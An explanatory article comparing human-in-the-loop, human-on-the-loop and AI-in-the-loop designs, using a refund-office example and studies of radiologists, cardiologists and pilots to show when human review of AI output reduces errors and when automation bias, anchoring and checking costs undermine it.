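# Human in the loop or AI in the loop: where human review of AI work adds safety and where it gives false comfort

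## What is the difference between a human in the loop and AI in the loop?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to handle claims, scans, applications or computer code combine it with people in two main ways. In an AI-in-the-loop design, people run the process and make the decisions, and AI does or supports particular steps. In a human-in-the-loop design, AI drives the process and a person approves, corrects or stops its output. Human review is one of the most common safeguards that companies and lawmakers propose for AI. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identified more than forty US government policies that required some human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. What human review can achieve depends a good deal on which design is used, but people often use one phrase for both.

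*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) draws the distinction with two examples. A video site that uses AI to choose what each viewer sees has a human in the loop. A person may flag an unsuitable video, and the AI takes the correction into account, but the AI still makes the choices. A clinic where software checks a doctor's prescriptions has AI in the loop. When the doctor prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, the software warns that the patient has diabetes. The doctor may reply that the acute pain comes first, or may change the prescription after learning of the diabetes. In both cases an expert and a machine exchange information about a decision, but the doctor could still treat patients without the software, while the video site could not recommend videos without the AI.

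Control is the main difference, and Natarajan and colleagues derive two others from it, in the sources of bias and in evaluation. A human-in-the-loop system is mainly exposed to bias in the historical data and expert knowledge that went into the model. An AI-in-the-loop system is exposed to that bias too, and also to the ways a person can misread the AI's output. Developers usually score a human-in-the-loop system on the model's own performance, such as its accuracy. For AI in the loop, Natarajan and colleagues want to evaluate the whole process by testing whether patients do better when the doctor has the software than when the doctor works without it.

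This division is too simple for a system in which a person must approve every output. The approver also has to interpret the AI's answers and sometimes misreads them, so human bias enters there too, and the model's accuracy alone does not measure how often the final decision is right. Both designs need to be tested with the person and the machine working together.

In a third arrangement, human on the loop, the AI acts without waiting while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate, which nothing passes until the person acts, and a person on the loop to a switch, which can divert a process that otherwise runs by itself. The paper extends human on the loop to include review after the fact, such as reading the logs each day or auditing a sample each week. Such a reviewer can change how the system treats future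 cases but comes too late to stop the decision under review. If the organisation holds back a batch of decisions until someone has looked through it, the review counts as real-time control, however slow, because the reviewer can act before anything takes effect.

In Baum and Laux's classification, a judge who consults a risk score before sentencing is a gate, because there is no sentence without the judge. A clerk who must click "approve" on a machine's decision is also a gate. Natarajan and colleagues would put the judge and the clerk in opposite designs.

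### Where the phrase comes from

In engineering, a control loop is a circuit in which sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends commands to a motor or a rudder, and the sensors pick up the result. A pilot who reads the instruments and moves the controls is part of that circuit. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA already divided control systems into those with and those without "a human in the loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues against the phrase.

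In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace today's use of "human in the loop" to three fields. The human is an operator who prevents harm in aviation, a person who authorises a grave action in the debate on autonomous weapons, and a person whose answers help to train the model in machine learning. The weapons debate also spread the related terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire while supervised by an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (out of the loop).

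Given this history, the phrase can mean many different things. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* collected three meanings from technology companies: AI assists a person, AI hands over to a person at key moments such as entering payment details, and a person checks AI's finished work. In *Humans in the Loop* (2019), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the music technologist Ge Wang applied the phrase to a tool that rewrites legal documents and lets the user adjust the amount of jargon with a slider. Natarajan and colleagues would call that AI in the loop.

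Researchers also use "human in the loop" inconsistently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, repeats a definition in which the person influences every decision cycle. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses the term for a system that works alone and passes only exceptions and doubtful cases to a person. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reserves it for handing the task to a person instead of the AI, and describes a person who revises the AI's output as "on the loop".

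The vagueness is useful to sellers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined their title, *Humanwashing*, on the model of "greenwashing". It refers to language that presents a system in the best light by mentioning a human without explaining what the human does. DiNapoli similarly complains that the label sets no minimum for involvement, so it covers both a person who understands the case and one who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

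### Three questions that classify a workflow

It is more useful to ask who judges first, what the default action is, and who sets the pace, but someone has to name the decision before asking. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping the distance.

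*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) separates AI-first workflows, in which the person sees a recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, from human-first workflows, in which the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. The order matters because a person who has already seen an answer no longer judges the case from scratch. Going first does not always mean having more authority, though. In Baum and Laux's breast-screening example, software first scans the mammograms and flags likely abnormalities, but the radiologist still decides on follow-up tests.

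*What is the default action?* This is what the process does if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux place the change in default between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation from 2000, although the scale treats it as one more step towards automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so an absent reviewer causes a delay. At level six, the computer goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time, so an absent reviewer lets every error through.

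When the system sets the pace, a reviewer can have a formal veto but lack the time to use it. DiNapoli describes a US Army system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics regard the human as out of the loop altogether. A slower version of this problem occurs in offices. Mitchell and colleagues observe that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, act and produce outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

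### One refund office, drawn two ways

Imagine an office that decides 10,000 refund claims a week. Each claim has a form, a receipt and a reason, and the office either pays or refuses it.

The clerk-led version is AI in the loop. AI sorts the incoming claims by type, checks that the receipt is there and that its date and amount match the form, and lists anything missing. A clerk then opens the file, reads the customer's reason, decides, and writes a line of explanation. If forty clerks each spend 35 hours a week on this, they have 84,000 minutes in total, or a little over eight minutes per claim. If the software fails, the clerks check the receipts themselves and the queue grows.

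In the AI-led version, AI reads the whole file, decides to pay or refuse, and drafts the explanation. A clerk sees the proposed decision and clicks to approve or change it. Since the clerks no longer work up each case, the manager keeps only ten, which leaves about two minutes per claim. If the software fails, nearly all work stops, because ten people cannot decide 10,000 claims. This arrangement is human in the loop. Changing one setting, so that each decision takes effect after 24 hours unless a clerk objects, would make it human on the loop.

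| | Clerks decide, AI prepares | AI decides, clerks approve | AI decides, clerks may object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AI in the loop | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
| Who judges first | The clerk | AI | AI |
| Default action | The claim waits | The claim waits | The AI's decision takes effect |
| Who sets the pace | The clerks | AI, and the manager who decides how many clerks to keep | The 24-hour limit |

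In both main versions, no claim moves until a clerk acts, so an auditor who asked only whether a human signs off every refund would find no difference between them. But in one office the clerk signs after forming a judgment from the file, while in the other the clerk signs to agree with a judgment already on the screen, after two minutes at most.

Some public bodies deliberately choose a human-led design. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* presents a system for planning offices, whose decisions have legal and social consequences. Its designers kept the human expert in the lead role and used AI to assist.

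Most real systems mix the two designs. Natarajan and colleagues describe them as nested, because a large task that doesn't suit automation, such as medical diagnosis, tends to contain well-defined pieces that do, such as spotting interactions between drugs. In the clerk-led refund office, the software might automatically return every claim that lacks a receipt, so AI would decide those claims and no clerk would see them. The AI-led office might send every claim above a certain sum to a clerk, who would decide it without a suggestion from the AI.

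Online platforms divide work in a similar way. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives content moderation as a standard case, in which a model removes obviously prohibited posts and people decide the ambiguous ones. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried a variant in which people first write keyword rules to mark the kinds of comment on which the model is trustworthy, and the model then acts only on those. This is attractive because large sites have too many comments for people to review each one.

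The mixture also shifts over time. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) describe systems that start as AI in the loop and become human in the loop as the software gains the ability to act, until people see only the risky or uncertain cases. They suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those actions safely. But if the refund clerks approved cases without reading them, a long run of approvals doesn't show that the AI's decisions were sound.

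### Terms for what happens at the check

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence. A clerk may be showing it when they approve a refusal even though the receipt in the file plainly supports the customer. The absence of a warning can have the same effect, as when the clerk overlooks a forged receipt because the AI didn't flag it. Vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them, so a clerk who would have noticed a wrong decision at nine in the morning may miss a similar one at eleven. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests. Mitchell and colleagues apply the term to people who supervise AI agents.

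The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. If the AI decides 100 claims wrongly and the clerks correct 60 of them, the catch rate is 60%. A false override occurs when the reviewer changes a correct AI output into a wrong one. Together with the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the number of false overrides determine the residual error, which is the share of claims that are wrong after review. When the AI is usually right, its correct decisions far outnumber its errors, so a clerk who overrules it freely may catch most of the errors and still leave more customers with a wrong answer than if no one had reviewed the AI's decisions.

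## How much can a human check reduce errors, and how much does it in practice?

The residual error follows from the AI's error rate (e), the catch rate (d) and the false-override rate (f), which is the number of false overrides as a share of the AI's correct outputs. A share e of all outputs starts out wrong, and the reviewer misses 1 − d of those. The other outputs, a share 1 − e, start out right, and the reviewer spoils f of those. Adding the missed errors to the spoiled outputs gives:

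residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the clerks in the AI-led refund office fix 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 10% of the week's 10,000 claims wrong, the clerks fix 600 of its 1,000 errors and miss 400. They also wrongly overturn 270 of its 9,000 correct decisions. The office ends the week with 670 wrong decisions, so review has cut the error rate from 10% to 6.7%.

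Then the office buys a better model that gets only 1% of claims wrong, and the same clerks check its decisions the same way. They correct 60 of its 100 errors but wrongly change 297 of its 9,900 correct decisions. That leaves 337 wrong decisions, an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 100 from the model alone.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. For these clerks, review breaks even when the AI's error rate is f/(d + f), or 4.8%. With the model that has a 1% error rate, clerks who still caught 60% of its errors would have to spoil less than 0.6% of its correct decisions, or about 60 a week, for review to reduce errors.

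The two rates will probably change when the model does. A better model probably makes fewer obvious errors, so the clerks may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Clerks who notice that the model is nearly always right may also overrule it less often, which reduces false overrides but lets more errors through. An office that upgrades its model therefore has to measure both again.

Review also narrows the difference between a good model and a bad one. When the AI's error rate falls by one percentage point, the residual error falls by only 1 − d − f of a point, which is 0.37 for these clerks. The nine-point gap between the two refund models shrank to 3.3 points after review. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a similar narrowing. In its experiment, GPT-4o did far better than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when each worked alone, but the gap shrank greatly when people worked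 with them.

Suppose a clerk ignores the AI's decisions, decides every claim afresh, and gets 8% of them wrong, whether or not the AI was right. The clerk corrects 92% of the AI's errors but makes 8% of its correct decisions wrong, so the residual error is 8% however accurate the AI is. For the two together to make fewer errors than either would alone, the clerk has to overrule the AI mainly where it is wrong.

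### When some errors cost more than others

Review of a very accurate system can save money even when it causes more errors than it prevents, if the errors it prevents are expensive enough. Suppose each of the 1% model's errors costs the refund office $500, because most of them are payments on forged claims. A false override costs only $40, because the customer complains and someone corrects the decision. Each week the clerks prevent 60 errors, which saves $30,000, and cause 297, which costs $11,880. Ten clerks working 35 hours at $30 an hour cost another $10,500. Review therefore saves the office $7,620 a week, although it more than triples the number of wrong decisions.

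In general, review pays when

e × d × (cost of an AI error) > (1 − e) × f × (cost of a false override) + (cost of reviewing one case)

Leaving wages aside, these clerks are worth having only if an error by the 1% model costs at least about five times as much as a false override. A false override can also cost more than a model error. If the clerks' false overrides were mostly payments on forged claims that the AI had rightly refused, review would lower accuracy and lose the office money.

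### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

A manager who learns that clerks miss 40% of the AI's errors may have two clerks check each claim. If the two clerks' misses were independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors, and the catch rate would rise from 60% to 84%.

But some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose half of the AI's errors are obvious, such as a refund for more than the price on the receipt, and every clerk catches them. The other half are subtle, such as a payment on a well-forged receipt, and each clerk has a 20% chance of catching them. One clerk still catches 60% overall. A second clerk finds nothing new among the obvious errors, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the subtle ones get past both. Together they catch 68% of all errors. Reaching 84% would take five such clerks on every claim.

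The share of errors that two equally skilled reviewers both miss is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. In this example, that is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The calculation for independent checks leaves out the variance, so it is correct only when all errors are equally hard to spot.

A second clerk also adds false overrides. If either clerk's objection is enough to change a decision, and their false overrides are independent, the false-override rate rises from 3% to 5.9%. With the model that errs on 10% of claims, the office would then make 852 wrong decisions a week, more than with one clerk. Changing a decision only when both clerks object would work better. They would catch 52% of the errors and wrongly change fewer than one in a thousand correct decisions, leaving 488 wrong. This gain also depends on the clerks' false overrides being independent.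 If the same confusing forms mislead both clerks, the false-override rate stays at 3% even when both must object, and the office makes 750 wrong decisions.

A person who checks an AI's work may share its blind spots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines can make correlated judgments because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A fake receipt that gets past the software will often get past the clerk too. So a clerk who decides 90% of all claims correctly may catch far fewer than 90% of the AI's errors, because the claims the AI gets wrong are harder than average.

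### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Selective referral saves labour by sending people only the cases that look doubtful. Suppose the referred tenth of the claims contains half of the AI's errors. If the clerks catch 60% of the errors they see, review removes 30% of all errors. Even perfect clerks could remove only 50%, because nobody reviews the claims that contain the other half. This maximum depends on how well the rule or confidence score picks out the errors, and errors the AI makes with high confidence may never reach a person.

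Even with that ceiling, referral can achieve much of the benefit of full review with far fewer reviews. With the 10% model, the 1,000 referred claims contain 500 errors. The clerks correct 300 of them and spoil 15 of the 500 correct decisions, leaving 715 wrong decisions across the office. Checking every claim would leave 670 but take ten times as many reviews. With the 1% model, the referred claims contain 50 errors. The clerks correct 30 but spoil 28 or 29 correct decisions, so the total barely changes. If the office kept all ten clerks, each referred claim could have about twenty minutes instead of two. That might well raise the catch rate for those claims, but it would not correct errors in claims that nobody refers.

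The table shows how many wrong decisions each of these arrangements leaves in 10,000 claims. The calculation assumes that two clerks' false overrides fall on unrelated claims.

| Arrangement | AI errs on 10% of claims | AI errs on 1% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 100 |
| One clerk checks every claim | 670 | 337 |
| Two clerks check every claim; either can change the decision | 852 | 617 |
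| Two clerks check every claim; both must agree to change it | 488 | 57 |
| One clerk checks the doubtful tenth | 715 | 99 |

### Do people with AI do better than AI alone?

To find out whether a reviewer adds accuracy, a researcher has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had done all three, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These yielded 370 effect sizes, each measuring the difference between the combination and either the person or the AI alone. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which puts results from different tasks on one scale.

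On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues call the improvement over people alone "augmentation". They did not find "synergy", their term for an improvement over both. An organisation that cared only about measured performance would therefore, on average, have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

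The average combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

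One set of experiments tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. If we treat the person as a reviewer of the AI's answers, people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird pictures, since the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more of the AI's answers than they corrected, a net loss of four correct answers in every hundred.

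Most of the systems in these experiments were not generative AI, so the results don't show whether the pattern holds for newer models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it included only the later studies, from 2022 and 2023.

The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search the literature, select the studies and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (0.35). The main finding of 2024 therefore still holds for the newer models.

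However, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. The other comparisons, more than nine-tenths of the total, can show whether AI helped the person but not whether the person helped the AI. A company could therefore read most of this literature without learning whether its reviewers improve the output. In comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of the 2024 paper made a related objection to using the word "synergy" when a strong AI merely improves a weaker person's performance, since Google and Word do the same. The revised paper uses "augmentation" for such cases.

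The automated method has its own weaknesses. The researchers audited only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They had an agent built on a different family of models check a larger sample, but they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. The studies' results also varied widely, so the average cannot predict what will happen in a particular office or clinic.

Both analyses offer some support for dividing the work between people and AI instead of having a person review the AI's complete answer. In the 2024 set, only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, which is too few for a firm result. In the 2026 set, some division of labour was associated with better results than both baselines. That favours AI in the loop, if the term means giving the software particular steps, but the researchers treat the finding as exploratory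 because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Why accurate advice may not help

The most detailed evidence on what goes wrong comes from chest X-rays. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They scored every answer against a standard set by five experienced chest radiologists.

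The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading in the best possible way would be more accurate than 86% of them. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the standard by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

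The average was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who had been confident without AI that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence can simply be added together. The model that fitted best was roughly:

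new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

Someone who combined the information correctly would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI's prediction added to their own reading. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

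Good advice can do harm if the person receiving it counts the same evidence twice, whereas underweighting the advice does not by itself make it harmful and only wastes some of its value. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and the AI gives a 40% chance of disease. Because most patients don't have the disease, the radiologist takes 40% as support and raises their estimate. But the AI's figure also reflects the shadow. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure for diseased patients with such a shadow, 40% is a reason to lower the estimate. Similarly, in the experiment, when the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a correct calculation would have lowered them.

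The researchers estimated that treating the AI as independent moved radiologists' judgments in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In about half, it moved them in the right direction but could move them too far. Accuracy fell in both groups of readings, but it rose enough in the remaining quarter to offset the losses.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to work out who should read it, weighing the cost of a radiologist's time against the cost of a missed disease. They put the radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed case of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At higher costs, the best policy used radiologists for up to 51% of cases, but in most of those the radiologist should work without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists could correctly combine the prediction with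 their own reading, the best policy would have them work with the AI far more often. The researchers conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately.

This result applies to a 2019 image classifier that gave a probability for each condition. The researchers leave open whether it also holds for generative AI, which can discuss a case. The average also hides differences between radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with the AI's help. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data and found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

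Cardiologists faced a simpler problem in another trial, because the AI missed no severe cases. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for a dangerous narrowing of the heart's main outlet valve. Five cardiologists read 200 ultrasound scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. A separate expert panel had judged that 100 of the patients had severe narrowing. The software flagged all 100, along with 18 of 50 patients with moderate narrowing and none of the other 50.

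The cardiologists recognised 79.4% of the severe cases without the software and 83.8% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The software had flagged every severe case, so the 16.2% that the cardiologists missed with its help were all false overrides. Most of the misses were in patients with severe narrowing but low pressure across the valve, a form that cardiologists often overlook. The software cut the average reading time from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes.

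Accepting every flag would have caught all the severe cases, but it would also have caused errors by labelling 18 patients with moderate narrowing as severe. Those patients did have signs of heart damage, however, and may have needed a closer look. In an earlier test on US patients the software detected only 82.2% of severe cases, so its perfect score here may partly reflect how the scans were selected. The panel also replaced eight scans on which it could not reach a firm conclusion, which removed some of the hardest cases. Echo IQ, the software's maker, sponsored the trial and employs one of its authors. A later analysis that left out the cardiologist whose accuracy fell with AI found a significant improvement, but choosing whom to exclude after seeing the results makes that finding weak.

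Doctors become more willing to agree with AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the share of the software's reported clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, with no change in patient deaths.

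The fall in rejections is good news if the radiologists learned to trust correct findings, which would lower the false-override rate, but not if they stopped catching the software's false alarms. An override count doesn't show which happened, because it includes both the errors reviewers correct and the correct outputs they spoil. Only 60 of the 357 changes the refund clerks make to the 1% model's decisions each week are corrections, so a manager would be wrong to take the total as proof of careful work.

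### When AI outperforms its likely reviewers

Some systems now outperform the people who might review them by so much that the hotel-review experiment looks like a better guide than the bird pictures. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

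Microsoft compared the system with physicians and did not test physicians as its reviewers, but its results show that reviewing the system would be difficult. A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed would lower its accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. To improve on the system, the physician would have to correct more errors than they introduced, and only 17% of the system's diagnoses are wrong. If they corrected 36% of those errors, the same share of cases that physicians solved alone, accuracy would rise only if they changed fewer than about 7% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Even 36% may be optimistic, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for physicians too.

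But checking a diagnosis can be easier than finding one. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still see that a blood test rules it out. The choice of reviewer also matters. Hospitals usually send such hard cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not include in the comparison, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026); a hospital study is to follow.

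A weaker partner can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study of more than 2,100 short medical case descriptions with known answers. Researchers collected over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models, then combined them to simulate groups of people, models, or both. Groups of models did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians, and mixed groups did better still. Adding a single model to a group of people, or a person to a group of models, raised accuracy substantially. When the models failed, people often knew the right diagnosis.

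The benefit was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a person and a model each get 20% of cases wrong, independently. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so they agree on a wrong answer in 4% of cases, and about 6% of their agreed answers are wrong. If there are fifty equally likely wrong diagnoses, they seldom choose the same one, and only about 0.1% of their agreed answers are wrong. Agreement between a person and a model on a rare disease is therefore much stronger evidence than their agreement that a claim should be refused.

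In these simulated groups, unlike in a normal review step, each diagnosis entered the pool separately, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a machine's answer, and nobody could reject a correct one out of habit. An organisation could copy this by having a person and a model answer separately and comparing the results, but it would need a full human judgment on every case. The study used written cases rather than real patients. As models improve, people may no longer get right the cases that models get wrong.

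### Average accuracy and rare, severe errors

Many organisations keep a person in the process to guard against disaster, and would accept slightly worse average performance in return. Nature Human Behaviour's referees raised this point against an early version of the 2024 meta-analysis. One argued that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes settings because they worry about unusual cases, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone agreed that it may be worth keeping people who reduce rare but very damaging errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. They proposed performance measures that weight each kind of error by its expected damage.

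The referee's argument assumes that supervisors catch the rare, severe errors, but an overall catch rate doesn't show whether they do. Suppose 95 of the 1% refund model's 100 weekly errors cost $50 each and the other five cost $5,000 each. Two groups of clerks could each catch 60% of the errors and prevent very different losses. Clerks who catch 57 ordinary errors and three severe ones prevent $17,850 in losses, while clerks who catch 60 ordinary errors and no severe ones prevent $3,000. A clerk who catches only the five severe errors prevents $25,000 with a catch rate of 5%.

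Experiments of the usual size are too small to measure this kind of protection. A severe error that occurs once in 2,000 cases, like the five in 10,000 refunds, has only about a 15% chance of appearing even once among 324 patients, the number in the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues had too few patients with a high predicted probability of disease to judge how well either people or the AI did on them. The aortic stenosis trial avoided this shortage by selecting patients so that half had severe disease, but it therefore did not test how well cardiologists detect severe disease when it is rare.

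Field data can be large enough. At that rate, the software would have made about 50 severe errors on the hospital system's 100,000 lung scans. Counting how many the radiologists caught would require establishing the true diagnosis wherever a radiologist and the software disagreed. The scans on which they agreed would need rechecking too, because an error both missed would look the same as a correct result.

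## Why do people accept machine answers that are wrong?

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the machine gives no warning and the person overlooks a problem they could have found. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong suggestion even though other evidence contradicts it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

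In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which an automated aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though they knew the instruments contradicting it were accurate. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

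The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated about 82%. They still followed it when the gauges showed that it was wrong, so too much faith in the aid does not explain these results.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that such a message was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

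### Attention, anchoring and the cost of checking

Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people do whatever takes the least effort, work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and tend to obey a source that seems to have authority. The most influential later account, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), puts more weight on attention. In it, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on pilots, operators and students. They used "complacency" for poor monitoring of a machine, which appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and "automation bias" for wrong decisions made with a machine's advice. They argued that the two overlap because both involve giving too little attention to the evidence that would expose the machine's error. Experts were prone to both, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them.

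Attention explains errors of omission well. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements as they looked for breast cancer. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the radiologists looked at fewer of the relevant areas and spent less time on them. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

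Errors of commission are harder to explain this way, because a suggestion gives the person a reason to look at the other instruments. Skitka's report distinguishes people who act without consulting those instruments from people who consult them but give them less weight than the computer. Parasuraman and Manzey added that people may look at a contradictory reading and fail to take it in. Putting the evidence next to the AI's answer would help only someone who had not looked. Skitka's results also complicate the idea that people simply move their attention to other work, because the students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

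Anchoring, the tendency for a first number or opinion to pull later judgments towards it, is a separate cause that doesn't require any trust in the source. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and whose sentences moved towards the number on the dice. In another experiment, researchers changed the asking prices on property listings, and estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience followed the false prices as much as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it.

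An AI's answer can affect a reviewer who doesn't especially trust the AI. A clerk who reads "refuse: receipt altered" before opening the file will probably look for signs of alteration, and may find some, since many genuine receipts are creased or faint. If the clerk had read the customer's explanation first, the same crease might have seemed unimportant.

The third cause is the cost of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify. A refund clerk can compare the date on a receipt with the date on a form in seconds, but may have to phone the shop to find out whether the receipt is genuine. If the clerk earns $30 an hour, a five-minute call costs $2.50. If one claim in 500 rests on a $500 forgery that the software has missed, a call saves $1 on average. The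 office would lose money by phoning about every claim, so some forgeries will get through even if nobody is careless.

A clerk also has different incentives from the office. Even if a call would save the office $10 on average, the clerk gains nothing from it and falls behind on a quota that allows two minutes per claim.

For this reason, *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi et al., 2009) objects to the word "over-reliance". It argues that the word suggests a misplaced attitude, which managers then try to correct with training or new procedures, although some of the errors have other causes. For example, more training would not help the clerk who has no time to phone the shop.

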